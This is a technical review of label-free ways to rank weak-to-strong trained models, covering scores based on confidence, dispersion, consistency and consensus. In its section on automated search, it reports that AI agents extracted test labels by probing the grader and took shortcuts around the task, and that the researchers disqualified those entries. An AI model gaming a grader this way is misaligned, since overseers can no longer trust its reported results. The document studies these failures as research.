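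The paper doesn't report rank correlations (ρ), but they can be calculated from its accuracies. Between pairs of tasks, ρ for the six methods ranges from −0.54 to 0.49. The average over both supervisors, GPT-2 and the larger Qwen-1.8B, is −0.02, so the methods' ranking on one of these tasks barely predicts their ranking on another. The ranking was somewhat more stable when the task stayed the same and the supervisor changed, with an average ρ of 0.33.

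Noise may account for some of this disagreement. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, all six SciQ accuracies lie between 88.1% and 89.6%, so their order would be uncertain even with true labels. The differences are larger with GPT-2, and on BoolQ three of the six methods produced students worse than their supervisor.

Lang, Huang and Li's method had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons. It trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model will answer a question correctly. If a correct answer is likely, training uses the strong model's answer instead of the weak label. The method needs no true labels for the task itself, but it is not label-free, because the classifier learns from true labels for ARC.

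This works only if the labeled task is similar enough to the new one. On SciQ, the ARC classifier had an AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance) for separating questions the model could answer from those it could not. On the math problems in GSM8K, its AUC was 0.48, compared with 0.69 for a classifier trained on GSM8K itself.

EleutherAI's results also varied between datasets. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets. If each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen about 1.3% of the time. But two tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the confidence loss must have trailed plain training by fairly large margins on the other five. A developer with a new dataset would benefit more from knowing whether it resembles those five than from knowing which method is better on average.

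Other changes to training, such as dropping the labels that a simple classifier disagreed with, worked on some datasets and failed badly on others. EleutherAI concluded that weak-to-strong training needs a validation signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

### More accurate weak labels do not always make a better student

Developers who filter weak labels have to decide how many to discard. A natural label-free rule is to keep only the labels most likely to be right. Shi and colleagues tested this rule on math problems. The weak model answered each problem ten times, and the researchers kept its most common answer if that answer appeared often enough, such as at least seven times for a threshold of 70%.

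Higher thresholds gave more accurate labels, but beyond some threshold the students stopped improving. Strict filtering removed many of the harder problems. In one training set, the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

To recover the discarded problems, the researchers added a second stage. The trained student answered them ten times each, and its most consistent answers joined the training data for a new student. With Llama 3 8B supervising Llama 3 70B, the accuracies on GSM8K were:

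| First-stage threshold | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0 | 80.9 |
| 60% | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| 70% | 80.3 | 81.2 |
| 80% | 80.1 | 80.7 |

Always using the strictest of these thresholds would give a regret of only 0.2 points after the first stage, but 0.8 points after the second, where it would mean picking the worst of the four students.

These differences are too small to establish an order. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems. If exactly one of two students is right on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.9 points, which is more than the range in the last column. The supervisor and the ceiling are only about 5.6 points apart, so that range corresponds to 0.14 in PGR.

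A third round, in which a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model supervised a 67-billion-parameter one, suggests that the best threshold also depends on the task. On GSM8K, the strictest of three thresholds (100%) produced the most accurate student, which scored 73.8% compared with 72.3% for the loosest. On the harder MATH benchmark, the loosest of three (30%) did best, scoring 22.4% compared with 21.4% for the strictest, but that difference is five problems out of 500. Shi and colleagues report that the best thresholds varied considerably between tasks and leave automatic selection to future work.

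### Automated search with a true-label grader

Wen and colleagues ran the most extensive search over training choices, in which AI agents raised PGR on chat preferences to 0.97, from the 0.23 that human researchers had reached. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The training data came from two collections of human preferences, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test included questions from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

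The human researchers had tuned four methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting the student's knowledge without supervision, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

This search shows that much better configurations existed than the ones the researchers had found, but not that a developer could identify them without labels, because the grader's PGR guided every stage. The agents could also use the PGR to pick runs that scored well by luck. Suppose an agent trains 50 seeds whose real accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and measuring them on the test set adds error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The seed with the highest measured accuracy will appear about 2.5 points better than average, but its advantage on new items will be only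 about 0.5 points.

An agent could work out an individual label from the grader by changing only its answer to that test item and seeing whether PGR rose or fell. Some agents did this for the five items they were least certain about. With unlimited submissions, an agent could recover the whole answer key this way. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of research.

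Agents also found shortcuts that bypassed weak-to-strong training. On math problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right. On coding problems, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, one ran the programs. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the researchers detected these shortcuts and disqualified the entries.

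*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later experiment outside weak-to-strong training, keeps the held-out data in a separate evaluator. Five agents work on a known alignment failure for up to 48 hours, and the method that scores best on a shared leaderboard wins. Isolating the data makes the labels harder to extract, but a method can still win by luck.

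### Training on a label-free score

One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.93 with a label-free score as part of its training objective. Burns and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that the answers of a good student should be consistent, and that researchers might be able to measure this without true labels. The agents' method put that idea into practice. It trained 16 students with different seeds, in the following steps:

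1. Fit a simple classifier to the strong model's internal activations, looking for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones without any labels. The weak labels determine only which end of the direction means "better".
2. Give more weight to training examples on which this classifier and the weak supervisor agree, and train the student on them for one pass.
3. Make a small random change to the student's weights, and separately make the opposite change. Score both versions on 200 unlabeled training examples, and move the weights towards the version with the higher score. Repeat this many times.
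4. Combine the predictions of the 16 students, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The score in step 3 rewards answers that are confident and do not depend on the order of the replies. As before, p and q are the probabilities that the student gives to the first-placed reply in the two orders. The score for one item is

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

and the student's score is the average over items. The first factor is the consistency score given earlier. The second is 1 if the student is certain and 0 if it is undecided.

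The following invented students show why a high score does not guarantee high accuracy. Suppose the longer reply is better in 60% of cases.

| Student | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the first reply, with probability 0.95 | 50% | 0.09 |
| Usually prefers the better reply, with probability 0.85 | 80% | 0.70 |
| Gives the opposite of all the second student's answers | 20% | 0.70 |
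| Always prefers the longer reply, with probability 0.98 | 60% | 0.96 |

The score correctly penalizes the first student, whose answers depend only on position. But the second and third students get the same score, because reversing every answer leaves it unchanged. The fourth has the highest score, although it is 20 points less accurate than the second.

In the agents' method, step 2 makes these failures less likely. The student has already learned from the weak labels when step 3 begins, so small changes are unlikely to reverse all its answers. The score is then used only to compare two slightly different versions of the same student. Ranking finished runs is harder, since they may have used different losses and learned different biases.

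The PGR of 0.93 is also the result of the whole combination, including the reweighted data and the 16 averaged students, so it does not isolate the score's contribution. The agents developed the method with the grader's help. If they tried many label-free objectives and kept the ones that raised PGR, one success is weak evidence of how such objectives usually perform.

If a developer uses the score for training as well as selection, students trained to maximize it will tend to score highly whether or not they are accurate. The developer would then be likely to favor them over plainly trained students for that reason alone, just as average confidence favors students trained with the confidence loss.

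### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the agents' methods worked on tasks not used in the search. They could adjust the hyperparameters for each new task but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on math but made results worse on code. This method relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much less accurate on code.

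The better method stayed ahead on both new tasks, but a comparison of only two methods is weak evidence that a longer ranking would transfer. The size of the gains did not transfer reliably. From the chat and math results alone, a developer would have expected the second method to help with code too, but it did not.

The researchers also tried a method in Anthropic's production training system, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the student. The method uses the weak model's confidence and the strong model's preferences to estimate how likely each weak label is to be right. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process twice. The best configuration scored 0.5 points higher on a held-out measure of helpfulness, a difference within the noise.

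The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences, well below the 0.97 and 0.93 of the two leading methods. The researchers tried only one method in the production test, so it provides no direct evidence about the leading two and doesn't show whether the order of the methods changes at scale.

They attribute the failure to the strong model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked the model only for a one-word choice between two replies, and suspect that letting it reason first might have worked better. A developer could measure the strength of these preferences before training, without true labels. Weak preferences might be a useful warning that a method is unsuitable, though one failed test is not enough to establish that they are.

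### A small experiment that would measure the ranking

An experiment with the two small Qwen models could provide the missing rank correlations. Researchers would train students on three tasks with true labels, such as judging chat replies, math answers and code. On each task, they would test four methods with five hyperparameter settings per method and two seeds per setting, for a total of 120 runs across the three tasks. Each training run in the agents' study took less than two hours, so the experiment would take less than 240 hours of training.

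For each run, they would save ten checkpoints, including several from the first pass through the data. They would then audit the label-free scores as described earlier, using about 4,000 labeled test items per task. That is usually enough to rank two similar students one point apart in accuracy.

The results should be separated by the type of choice:

- For stopping points, researchers would compute τ and regret among the ten checkpoints of each run, and compare the regret with that of keeping the last checkpoint.
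- For hyperparameters, they would average the two seeds and compare the five settings of each method. This gives 10 pairs per method and 120 pairs over the three tasks.
- For methods, they would compare the four averages on each task, which gives only 18 pairs in total. A random score has a 1 in 24 chance of ordering four methods perfectly on one task, but only about a 1 in 14,000 chance of doing so on all three.

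Computing a single τ over all the candidates would hide these differences. A score might be good at detecting when a run has trained for too long but bad at comparing losses, and the many pairs of checkpoints would dominate τ.

Reusing the agents' runs would be an even easier first step. If the logs still contain the agents' submitted predictions, researchers could compute agreement, confidence and dispersion for hundreds of configurations whose PGR the grader has already measured. However, the agents chose those configurations while trying to raise PGR, so the pool would contain many near-copies of successful runs and fewer of the ordinary failures that a developer needs a score to detect.

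## How well do confidence, dispersion and consistency scores rank models?

Scores computed from one model's own outputs are the easiest label-free estimators to compute, because they need neither other models nor the supervisor's labels. Most tests of how well they rank models used image classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of image. The best score in those tests was the nuclear norm, with an average ρ of 0.88. It may do little better than plain confidence on balanced two-class tasks, which are common in weak-to-strong experiments.

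### The scores and a small example

Each score starts from a table with one row per test item and one column per class. The entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to class j on item i, and m is the number of items.

Mean confidence averages the highest probability in each row:

mean confidence = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ pᵢⱼ

Negative entropy uses the whole row. It is zero when the model is certain about every item, and it falls as the probabilities spread over more classes:

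negative entropy = (1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

Thresholded confidence is the share of items on which a model's confidence exceeds a cut-off. The developer sets the cut-off for each model from that model's accuracy on labeled items. If a model is overconfident on both the labeled and the new items, its cut-off is higher, which removes much of the bias.

A weak-to-strong developer would have to set the cut-off with weak labels. The share of items above it would then equal the student's agreement with its supervisor, and would probably stay about the same on new items from the same task. The score would therefore have much the same problems as weak-label agreement.

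Suppose two models answer four yes/no items:

| Item | True answer | Model A, probability of yes | Model B, probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | No | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4 | No | 0.80 | 0.30 |

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Negative entropy (bits) | −0.44 | −0.70 |
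| Share above a cut-off of 0.75 | 100% | 75% |
| Entropy of the average prediction (bits) | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The three confidence scores rank model A first, although it predicts yes for every item. Dispersion and the nuclear norm rank model B first. But none of these scores depends on which row belongs to which item. Swapping model B's predictions for items 2 and 3 would halve its accuracy and leave every score the same.

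### Why the nuclear norm rises with both confidence and spread

The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in its rows. Dividing this sum by √(m × k) keeps the score between 0 and 1 when there are at least as many items (m) as classes (k).

The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is larger for confident predictions. For example, a row of 0.95 and 0.05 contributes 0.905, while a row of 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 0.5. For a given sum of squares, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, is largest when they are all equal. If every row is the same, only one singular value is above zero, so a high nuclear norm requires predictions that are both confident and varied.

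With two classes, the definition simplifies. Let x be the probability of yes minus 0.5. Then

nuclear norm = √(0.25 + mean of x² + standard deviation of x)

Confidence, measured by the mean of x², is 0.164 for model A and 0.095 for model B. The standard deviation, which is zero if a model gives every item the same probability, is 0.061 for model A and 0.304 for model B. Model B's larger spread outweighs its lower confidence.

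Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, tested whether combining certainty and diversity ranks models better than using either alone. Their score compares the products of a model's class probabilities with those of an ideal model that is certain of every answer and predicts each class at its expected frequency. The combined score ranked models better on six test sets. On DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles, ρ was 0.41 for certainty, 0.14 for diversity and 0.74 for the combination. On one set of small photographs, however, the combination was only slightly better than certainty alone (0.89 against 0.88).

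### Results for image classifiers

The largest comparison is the one by Deng and colleagues, who tested 12 scores on 13 test sets. For the six ImageNet sets, the pool was 180 classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet and 90 vision-language models, which match images to text descriptions without training on the task. The other pools included 65 networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 45 that look for tumors in tissue slides, and 66 that identify animals in camera-trap pictures. The values of ρ for five of the scores were:

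| Test set | Mean confidence | Negative entropy | Thresholded confidence | Entropy of average prediction | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photos) | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-S (sketches) | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ObjectNet | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Blur | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-A (photos chosen to fool a classifier) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.83 | −0.55 | 0.84 |
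| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| CINIC | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 (tumor slides) | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| DomainNet | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
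| iWildCam (animals) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.88 |
| *Average, each group of test sets weighted equally* | *0.66* | *0.58* | *0.76* | *0.53* | *0.88* |

Of the 12 scores, the nuclear norm had the best average and never fell below 0.73. Thresholded confidence came first on five test sets, more than the nuclear norm did, but had some of the worst failures. It depends on labeled data similar to the test items, and its cut-offs stop working when the test items differ too much from that data.

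Weighted τ, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, shows the same pattern. Thresholded confidence averaged 0.92 on the ImageNet sets, 0.82 on the CIFAR-10 sets and 0.39 on the last three sets in the table. The nuclear norm averaged 0.90, 0.84 and 0.75 on the same three groups. In an earlier study by Tu and colleagues, which used a similar pool, mean confidence averaged 0.81 on ImageNet and 0.53 on CIFAR-10.

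Relying on confidence alone is risky because models often give too many unfamiliar images the same few labels, and can do so confidently. On images with heavy noise, mean confidence was almost useless, whereas the nuclear norm had a ρ of 0.94.

Almost every score ranked models poorly on the tumor slides. Tu and colleagues tested five scores on them, and none exceeded 0.42. They suspect that the models relied on misleading features of the training images, so models with similar accuracy on familiar slides could differ in accuracy on new ones.

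Some of the published values need checking. Four of the 12 scores have the same correlations to three decimal places on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, so these two rows may not be independent evidence. For thresholded confidence on the tumor slides, the 2025 study reports 0.111 and the 2024 study reports −0.111, both with 45 models. Using the negative value would lower that score's overall average from 0.76 to 0.74.

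### Unequal class frequencies

Ranking models by dispersion, measured as the entropy of the average prediction, reversed much of their accuracy order on ImageNet-A and iWildCam. Some classes in these datasets are much more common than others, so a good model should predict the common classes more often, which lowers its dispersion.

The nuclear norm can misrank models in the same way. Suppose 90% of the true answers are yes. A model that is certain and always right has a nuclear norm of 0.89. A model that is certain but answers yes to exactly half the items has a nuclear norm of 1, although its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. If the true answers are split 60/40, the perfect model scores 0.995, so a mild imbalance matters only when the candidates' scores are very close.

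Deng and colleagues tested class imbalance by removing images from some classes, but only for estimating one model's accuracy on different datasets. Mean confidence remained reliable at every level of imbalance. The dispersion scores did badly throughout, and the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 40% as many images as the most common one.

A developer who knows the true class frequencies can avoid this problem by comparing each model's average prediction with them. For pairs of chat replies in random order, the better reply comes first half the time, so the average prediction should be 50%.

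### Ranking models and ranking datasets

In the same study, the scores that best estimated one model's accuracy on many datasets mostly also ranked models well. Across the 12 scores, the rank correlation between the published averages for the two tasks is 0.73. The nuclear norm came first on both tasks, with an average R² of 0.98 on the dataset task.

The main exceptions were two scores that use the entropy of the average prediction. That entropy alone fell from fifth place to eleventh. A score that subtracts the average entropy of individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction fell from third to seventh. Both scores reward predictions that are spread evenly over the classes, but some of the test sets used to rank models had uneven classes.

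Estimation error is also a poor guide to ranking. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, measured how far average confidence was from the accuracy of 75 image models. The table compares their errors with the rank correlations from the larger pool above:

| Test set | Mean absolute error, 75 models | ρ of mean confidence, larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.3 points | 0.71 |
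| ImageNet-R | 11.3 points | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-S | 12.4 points | 0.86 |
| ObjectNet | 12.7 points | 0.88 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.4 points | 0.75 |

The test set with the smallest error had the lowest rank correlation. The comparison is rough because the pools differ and Shi's team first rescaled the models' confidence.

Rammouz and colleagues also tested average confidence, but for ranking domains by one classifier's accuracy. They had GPT-4o-mini label the texts itself and used its average confidence in each domain to predict how well the classifier would do there. The average ρ was only 0.25 for tweets from different cities and 0.16 for product reviews, lower than for the best error predictors.

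Their study found that a ranking is reliable only if the domains differ enough in accuracy and the predicted errors match the classifier's real ones. Rankings were more stable when the researchers placed artificial errors on items that the predictor had already flagged than when they placed them at random.

A method can predict errors accurately without helping to rank models. The most accurate error predictor for the tweets was right about 82.5% of the time. The classifiers averaged 81% accuracy, so a predictor that never predicted an error would have been right almost as often. But it would have given every city the same estimate, so it would have provided no ranking.

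### Consistency when the input changes

To measure consistency, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, rotated images or removed their color. Let c and c′ be the model's confidence in its answers to the original and changed images. For each image,

effective invariance = √(c × c′) if the two answers match, and 0 otherwise

The model's score is the average over all images. Across 150 ImageNet classifiers, ρ was above 0.84 for rotation on the main test sets and above 0.82 for color removal. On two very hard sets, where 83 of the models had less than 20% accuracy, ρ ranged from 0.70 to 0.86.

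Measuring only the distance between the two sets of probabilities worked much less well. An undecided model might change its probability of yes from 0.51 to 0.49, which reverses its answer but counts as a tiny difference. Larger distances should go with lower accuracy, so the correlation between them should be negative. For a standard distance measure, it was −0.86 on ordinary ImageNet photos but only −0.30, −0.17 and 0.13 on three harder sets. Counting matching answers while ignoring confidence also tracked accuracy less closely than effective invariance did.

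A language model that always picks the same option is perfectly consistent, even if it is inaccurate, but its low dispersion can reveal the problem. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each multiple-choice question. Six of the models had nearly identical accuracies on every benchmark, averaging 24% with four options, probably because they always chose the same option.

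Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, tested a pool of models closer to a set of weak-to-strong students. Their 3,222 models included 545 fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa, which differed in training domain, batch size, regularization and the share of randomly changed training labels. They generated ten altered versions of each test item and scored each model by the share that received its most common answer. This score correlated strongly with accuracy on new domains and beat the alternatives in all but one comparison.

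Two features of that experiment limit what it implies for weak-to-strong training. The researchers tried to stop every run at the same training loss and discarded the roughly one third of RoBERTa runs that did not reach it. This removed much of the variation in training length that a developer would have to judge. They also added label noise to create a wide enough range of accuracies. Random noise may make answers less stable in a way that a supervisor's consistent errors do not.

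### What may carry over to weak-to-strong students

No published study appears to have measured how well these scores rank weak-to-strong students, so most of what follows is inference. Dispersion should detect a student that gives nearly every item the same answer, if the developer knows roughly how common each answer should be.

The nuclear norm's advantage over mean confidence may not carry over. In a two-class task, suppose every student's average prediction is an even split. The formula above then simplifies to

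nuclear norm = 0.5 + √(mean of x²)

Mean confidence is 0.5 plus the average distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, so it and the nuclear norm will usually rank the students in almost the same order. But the nuclear norm did far better than mean confidence on the two-class tumor slides, probably because those models differed in how often they predicted a tumor. Training with the confidence loss would remove much of this variation, because that loss counts exactly half of each batch as yes.

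Weak-to-strong students usually share a base model, but training can make some much more confident than others. Suppose one student gives every answer a probability of 0.70 and answers yes half the time. A second student gives the same answers, but training has doubled their log-odds, which raises the probabilities to 0.84. Mean confidence and the nuclear norm both rise from 0.70 to 0.84, while accuracy stays the same. Effective invariance would probably rise too. Counting how often a student's answer stays the same when a question is reworded would avoid this bias if the two students also agree on the reworded questions, so it could be the better choice here even though it did worse on images.

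Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, provide direct evidence that students differ in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to choose the more harmless of two replies, then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities a model gives its predictions and how often those predictions are correct. This error tended to be larger for larger students, and it fell and then rose as the supervisor's size increased. Mean confidence could therefore rank one supervisor's students above another's even when their accuracy is the same.

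Training for more passes lowered both accuracy and calibration error, and the largest GPT-2 student eventually became less accurate than its supervisor. Whether mean confidence would detect the drop in accuracy depends on whether the student is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose accuracy falls from 92% to 90% and calibration error from 6 to 3 points. If the student is always overconfident, its mean confidence falls from 98% to 93%, correctly indicating the decline. If it is always underconfident, its mean confidence rises from 86% to 87%, so the worse checkpoint ranks first. Expected calibration error does not show which case applies.

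The results for checkpoints of image classifiers are encouraging, but the task was probably easier. Tu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten passes over the training data while training four networks, and their combined score ranked each network's checkpoints with a ρ above 0.93. Networks usually improve a lot over a full training run, so most pairs of checkpoints were probably far apart in accuracy.

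The models in the large image pools also varied widely in accuracy. On ImageNet-R, for example, four of the models Shi's team tested ranged from 33% to 68%. If the accuracies in a pool have a standard deviation of 10 points, a correlation of 0.94 implies an estimation error of about 3.6 points, by the formula given earlier. With the same error, the correlation would be only about 0.48 among students whose accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points.

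## How well does agreement with other models rank them?

A model's own outputs may not show that it is confidently wrong, but a second model that makes different mistakes will disagree with it. Consensus ranking scores each candidate by how closely its answers match the rest of the pool's. In published audits, it usually separated poor candidates from average ones but often misplaced the best. Students of one weak supervisor are hard to rank this way because they have learned many of the same mistakes.

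### Three candidates and six items

The simplest method treats the majority answer to each item as the correct label and counts how often each candidate matches that label. Suppose candidates A, B and C answer six yes/no items. The last column shows a second version of C, and wrong answers are in italics.

| Item | True answer | A | B | C | C, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | *No* | Yes | *No* |
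| 2 | No | No | *Yes* | No | *Yes* |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | *No* | *No* |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | *No* | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No | *Yes* | No |
| 6 | No | *Yes* | No | No | No |

With the first version of C, no two candidates are wrong on the same item, so the majority is always right. A agrees with the majority on five items, B on four and C on three, so agreement ranks them correctly.

The second version of C also gets three items right, but it shares both of B's mistakes, so the majority is now wrong on items 1 and 2. B matches the majority on all six items, C on five and A on three. A, the most accurate candidate, has fallen from first to last and ρ is now −0.5, although no candidate's accuracy has changed.

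### Inferring reliability from agreement

Other methods estimate how reliable each candidate is and give more weight to the reliable ones. If there are two classes and the candidates' errors are independent, the agreement between two candidates with accuracies a₁ and a₂ satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three candidates give three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies without labels. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Then (2a − 1)² for A is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90% or 10%. The same calculation gives 80% or 20% for B and 70% or 30% for C. Agreement alone cannot rule out the lower values, so the method has to assume that the candidates are better than chance.

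The estimates are sensitive to shared errors. If models A, B and C have true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and make errors independently, B and C are both wrong on 6% of items. If they are both wrong on 15% instead, they agree on 80% of items, and the equations estimate accuracies of 75% for A, 97% for B and 82% for C. B ranks above A once B and C are both wrong on more than 8% of items, and A ranks last once they are both wrong on more than 12%.

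The model-selection method by Hu and colleagues, described briefly earlier, also estimates a value for each item. It has four steps:

1. Discard the items on which all models agree, since these don't help to separate them.
2. Take a majority vote on each remaining item. Each model's starting reliability is the share of items on which it matches the vote, and each item's starting difficulty is the share of models that do not.
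3. Adjust both sets of values repeatedly to make the observed answers as probable as possible.
4. Rank the models by their final reliability.

A model with reliability β correctly answers an item with value α with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A larger α makes a correct answer more likely, so α measures how easy the item is, although the paper calls it difficulty.

### The first audits, in information retrieval

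Researchers first tested consensus rankings on search systems. At the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), teams run their systems on the same topics and submit lists of documents, and human assessors judge which documents are relevant. *Ranking Retrieval Systems Without Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan, 2001) tried to rank the systems without those judgments. They pooled the top documents from all systems, picked some at random and scored each system as if those documents were the relevant ones. A document found by ten systems appeared ten times in the pool, so it was more likely to be picked.

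Aslam and Savell (2003), in *On the Effectiveness of Evaluating Retrieval Systems*, argued that this method measures popularity instead of performance. To test the idea, they scored each system only by how similar its results were to those of the others. For two systems, similarity was the number of documents that both returned, divided by the number that at least one returned. The values of Kendall's τ were:

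| Data | Random relevance, compared with true order | Similarity, compared with true order | The two methods, compared with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-3 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| TREC-5 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| TREC-6 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| TREC-7 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| TREC-8 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

The two methods gave similar orders and were about equally accurate. With a τ between 0.39 and 0.52, random relevance put roughly 70% to 76% of pairs in the right order. Both methods ranked the best systems among the poor ones, because the best systems found documents that the others missed.

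This failure depends on the pool. *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation* (Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2010) tested the random-relevance method on 16 datasets and found τ from 0.44 to 0.74. The method ranked the best of 129 systems 113th on TREC-8, but ranked the best of 66 systems first on a set of genomics searches. τ was almost the same in both cases (0.54 and 0.56), so it did not indicate whether the top choice was right.

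Hauff and colleagues attribute the worst misplacements to human involvement. The best results on the early datasets relied heavily on manual work, such as reordering documents, so they differed from the automatic systems' results. The method did better when the best system was automatic or needed little human help, but it put the best system first on only two of the 16 datasets.

#### Near-copies and unusual systems

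Teams could submit several runs of the same system, and these runs raised each other's agreement scores. Spoerri (2007), in *Using the structure of overlap between search results to rank retrieval systems*, therefore kept one run per system and penalized systems for documents that no other system found. Spoerri reports higher correlations than earlier methods, but Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, point out that this experiment kept each team's best run, and identifying the best run required the true judgments. When Hauff and colleagues included all runs, Spoerri's method beat random relevance on only three of 16 datasets.

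The same problem arises in a hyperparameter sweep, where ten checkpoints from one run could outvote three independent runs. A developer could limit this by counting only one checkpoint per run, chosen by a fixed rule such as taking the last one.

Another proposed remedy is to build the consensus only from the half of the systems that differ most from the average. Sakai and Lin found that this did not work well. Unusual systems can be very good or very bad, so a consensus built from them may be no better. On newer data, counting how many systems returned each document worked as well as any other method they tested.

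### Results for classifiers

Jung and Lease applied consensus ranking to ten classifiers that judged whether documents were relevant. One method estimated each classifier's error rates. Another, simpler method labeled every item with the answer of a randomly chosen classifier and averaged the results over 1,000 repeats. In the final test, the random method ranked the classifiers by accuracy with a ρ of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the method that estimated error rates. On the validation data, majority voting ranked the classifiers by accuracy less well than all nine other methods.

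The fitted model correctly ranked the least accurate classifier last. That classifier was also the most unusual, since the documents it marked as relevant overlapped very little with those the others chose. But in the early retrieval data, the unusual systems included the best ones, so low agreement doesn't show whether a candidate is better or worse than the others.

Hu and colleagues tested their method on 165 models across seven datasets, including the Java and Amazon datasets discussed earlier. Twenty models that identify animals in camera-trap images had accuracies within 1.54 points of each other, and ρ was only 0.39. On pictures from new cameras, the same models' accuracies differed by up to 11.5 points and ρ rose to 0.91. The Amazon models' accuracies differed by only 1.24 points, but ρ was still 0.80. The Amazon test set was almost six times larger than the first camera-trap set,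 which may partly explain the difference.

Hu and colleagues' method was less reliable at picking the best model than at ordering all the models. It missed the best model on four of the seven original test sets. On Java programs from new sources, ρ was 0.85, but none of its top three models were in the true top three.

Consensus also failed when most models were often wrong. On handwritten digits with the strongest elastic distortion, ρ was −0.45, so the order was partly reversed. Across all datasets, most good rankings came from pools with average accuracy above 50%.

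### When models judge other models

A panel of models can also grade the candidates' answers. The consensus is then about how good each answer is, so different answers can receive the same grade. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) combines such grades using two kinds of weight that don't require labels. It gives more weight to items on which the candidates' scores vary more and to judges that agree more with the rest of the panel.

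They ranked 13 models on science and reasoning questions and checked the order against known answers:

| Method | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Judge weights only | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Item weights only | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Both weights | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The rise in τ means that about four more of the 78 pairs are in the right order. The pool ranged from GPT-4o to a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so many of the pairs were probably easy to order.

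The judge weights protected the ranking from random errors but not from shared ones. Adding a judge that gave random scores lowered ρ to 0.85 for the plain average, but ρ stayed at 0.95 with both weights. Another test added judges that all made the same systematic error. Once there were five of these and four good judges, the five formed the consensus, received all the weight and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein therefore recommend using judges from different companies, whose errors are less likely to coincide.

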